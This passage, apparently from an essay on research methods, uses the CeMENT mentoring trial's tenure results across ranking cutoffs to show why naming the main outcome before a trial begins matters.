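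CeMENT shows why it matters to name the main outcome in advance. The organizers registered the trial only after it had begun, because the association had no registry when the trial started. Attending raised the chance of tenure at one of the world's top 50 economics departments by 9.3 percentage points. For the top 100 and top 200, the increases were smaller and not significant, and tenure at unranked institutions fell by 12 points. A researcher could present the workshop as a success or as having no effect on tenure, depending on which ranking cutoff they chose. Ginther and colleagues published all of these results, but readers have no plan registered in advance that shows which one the researchers meant to rely on.
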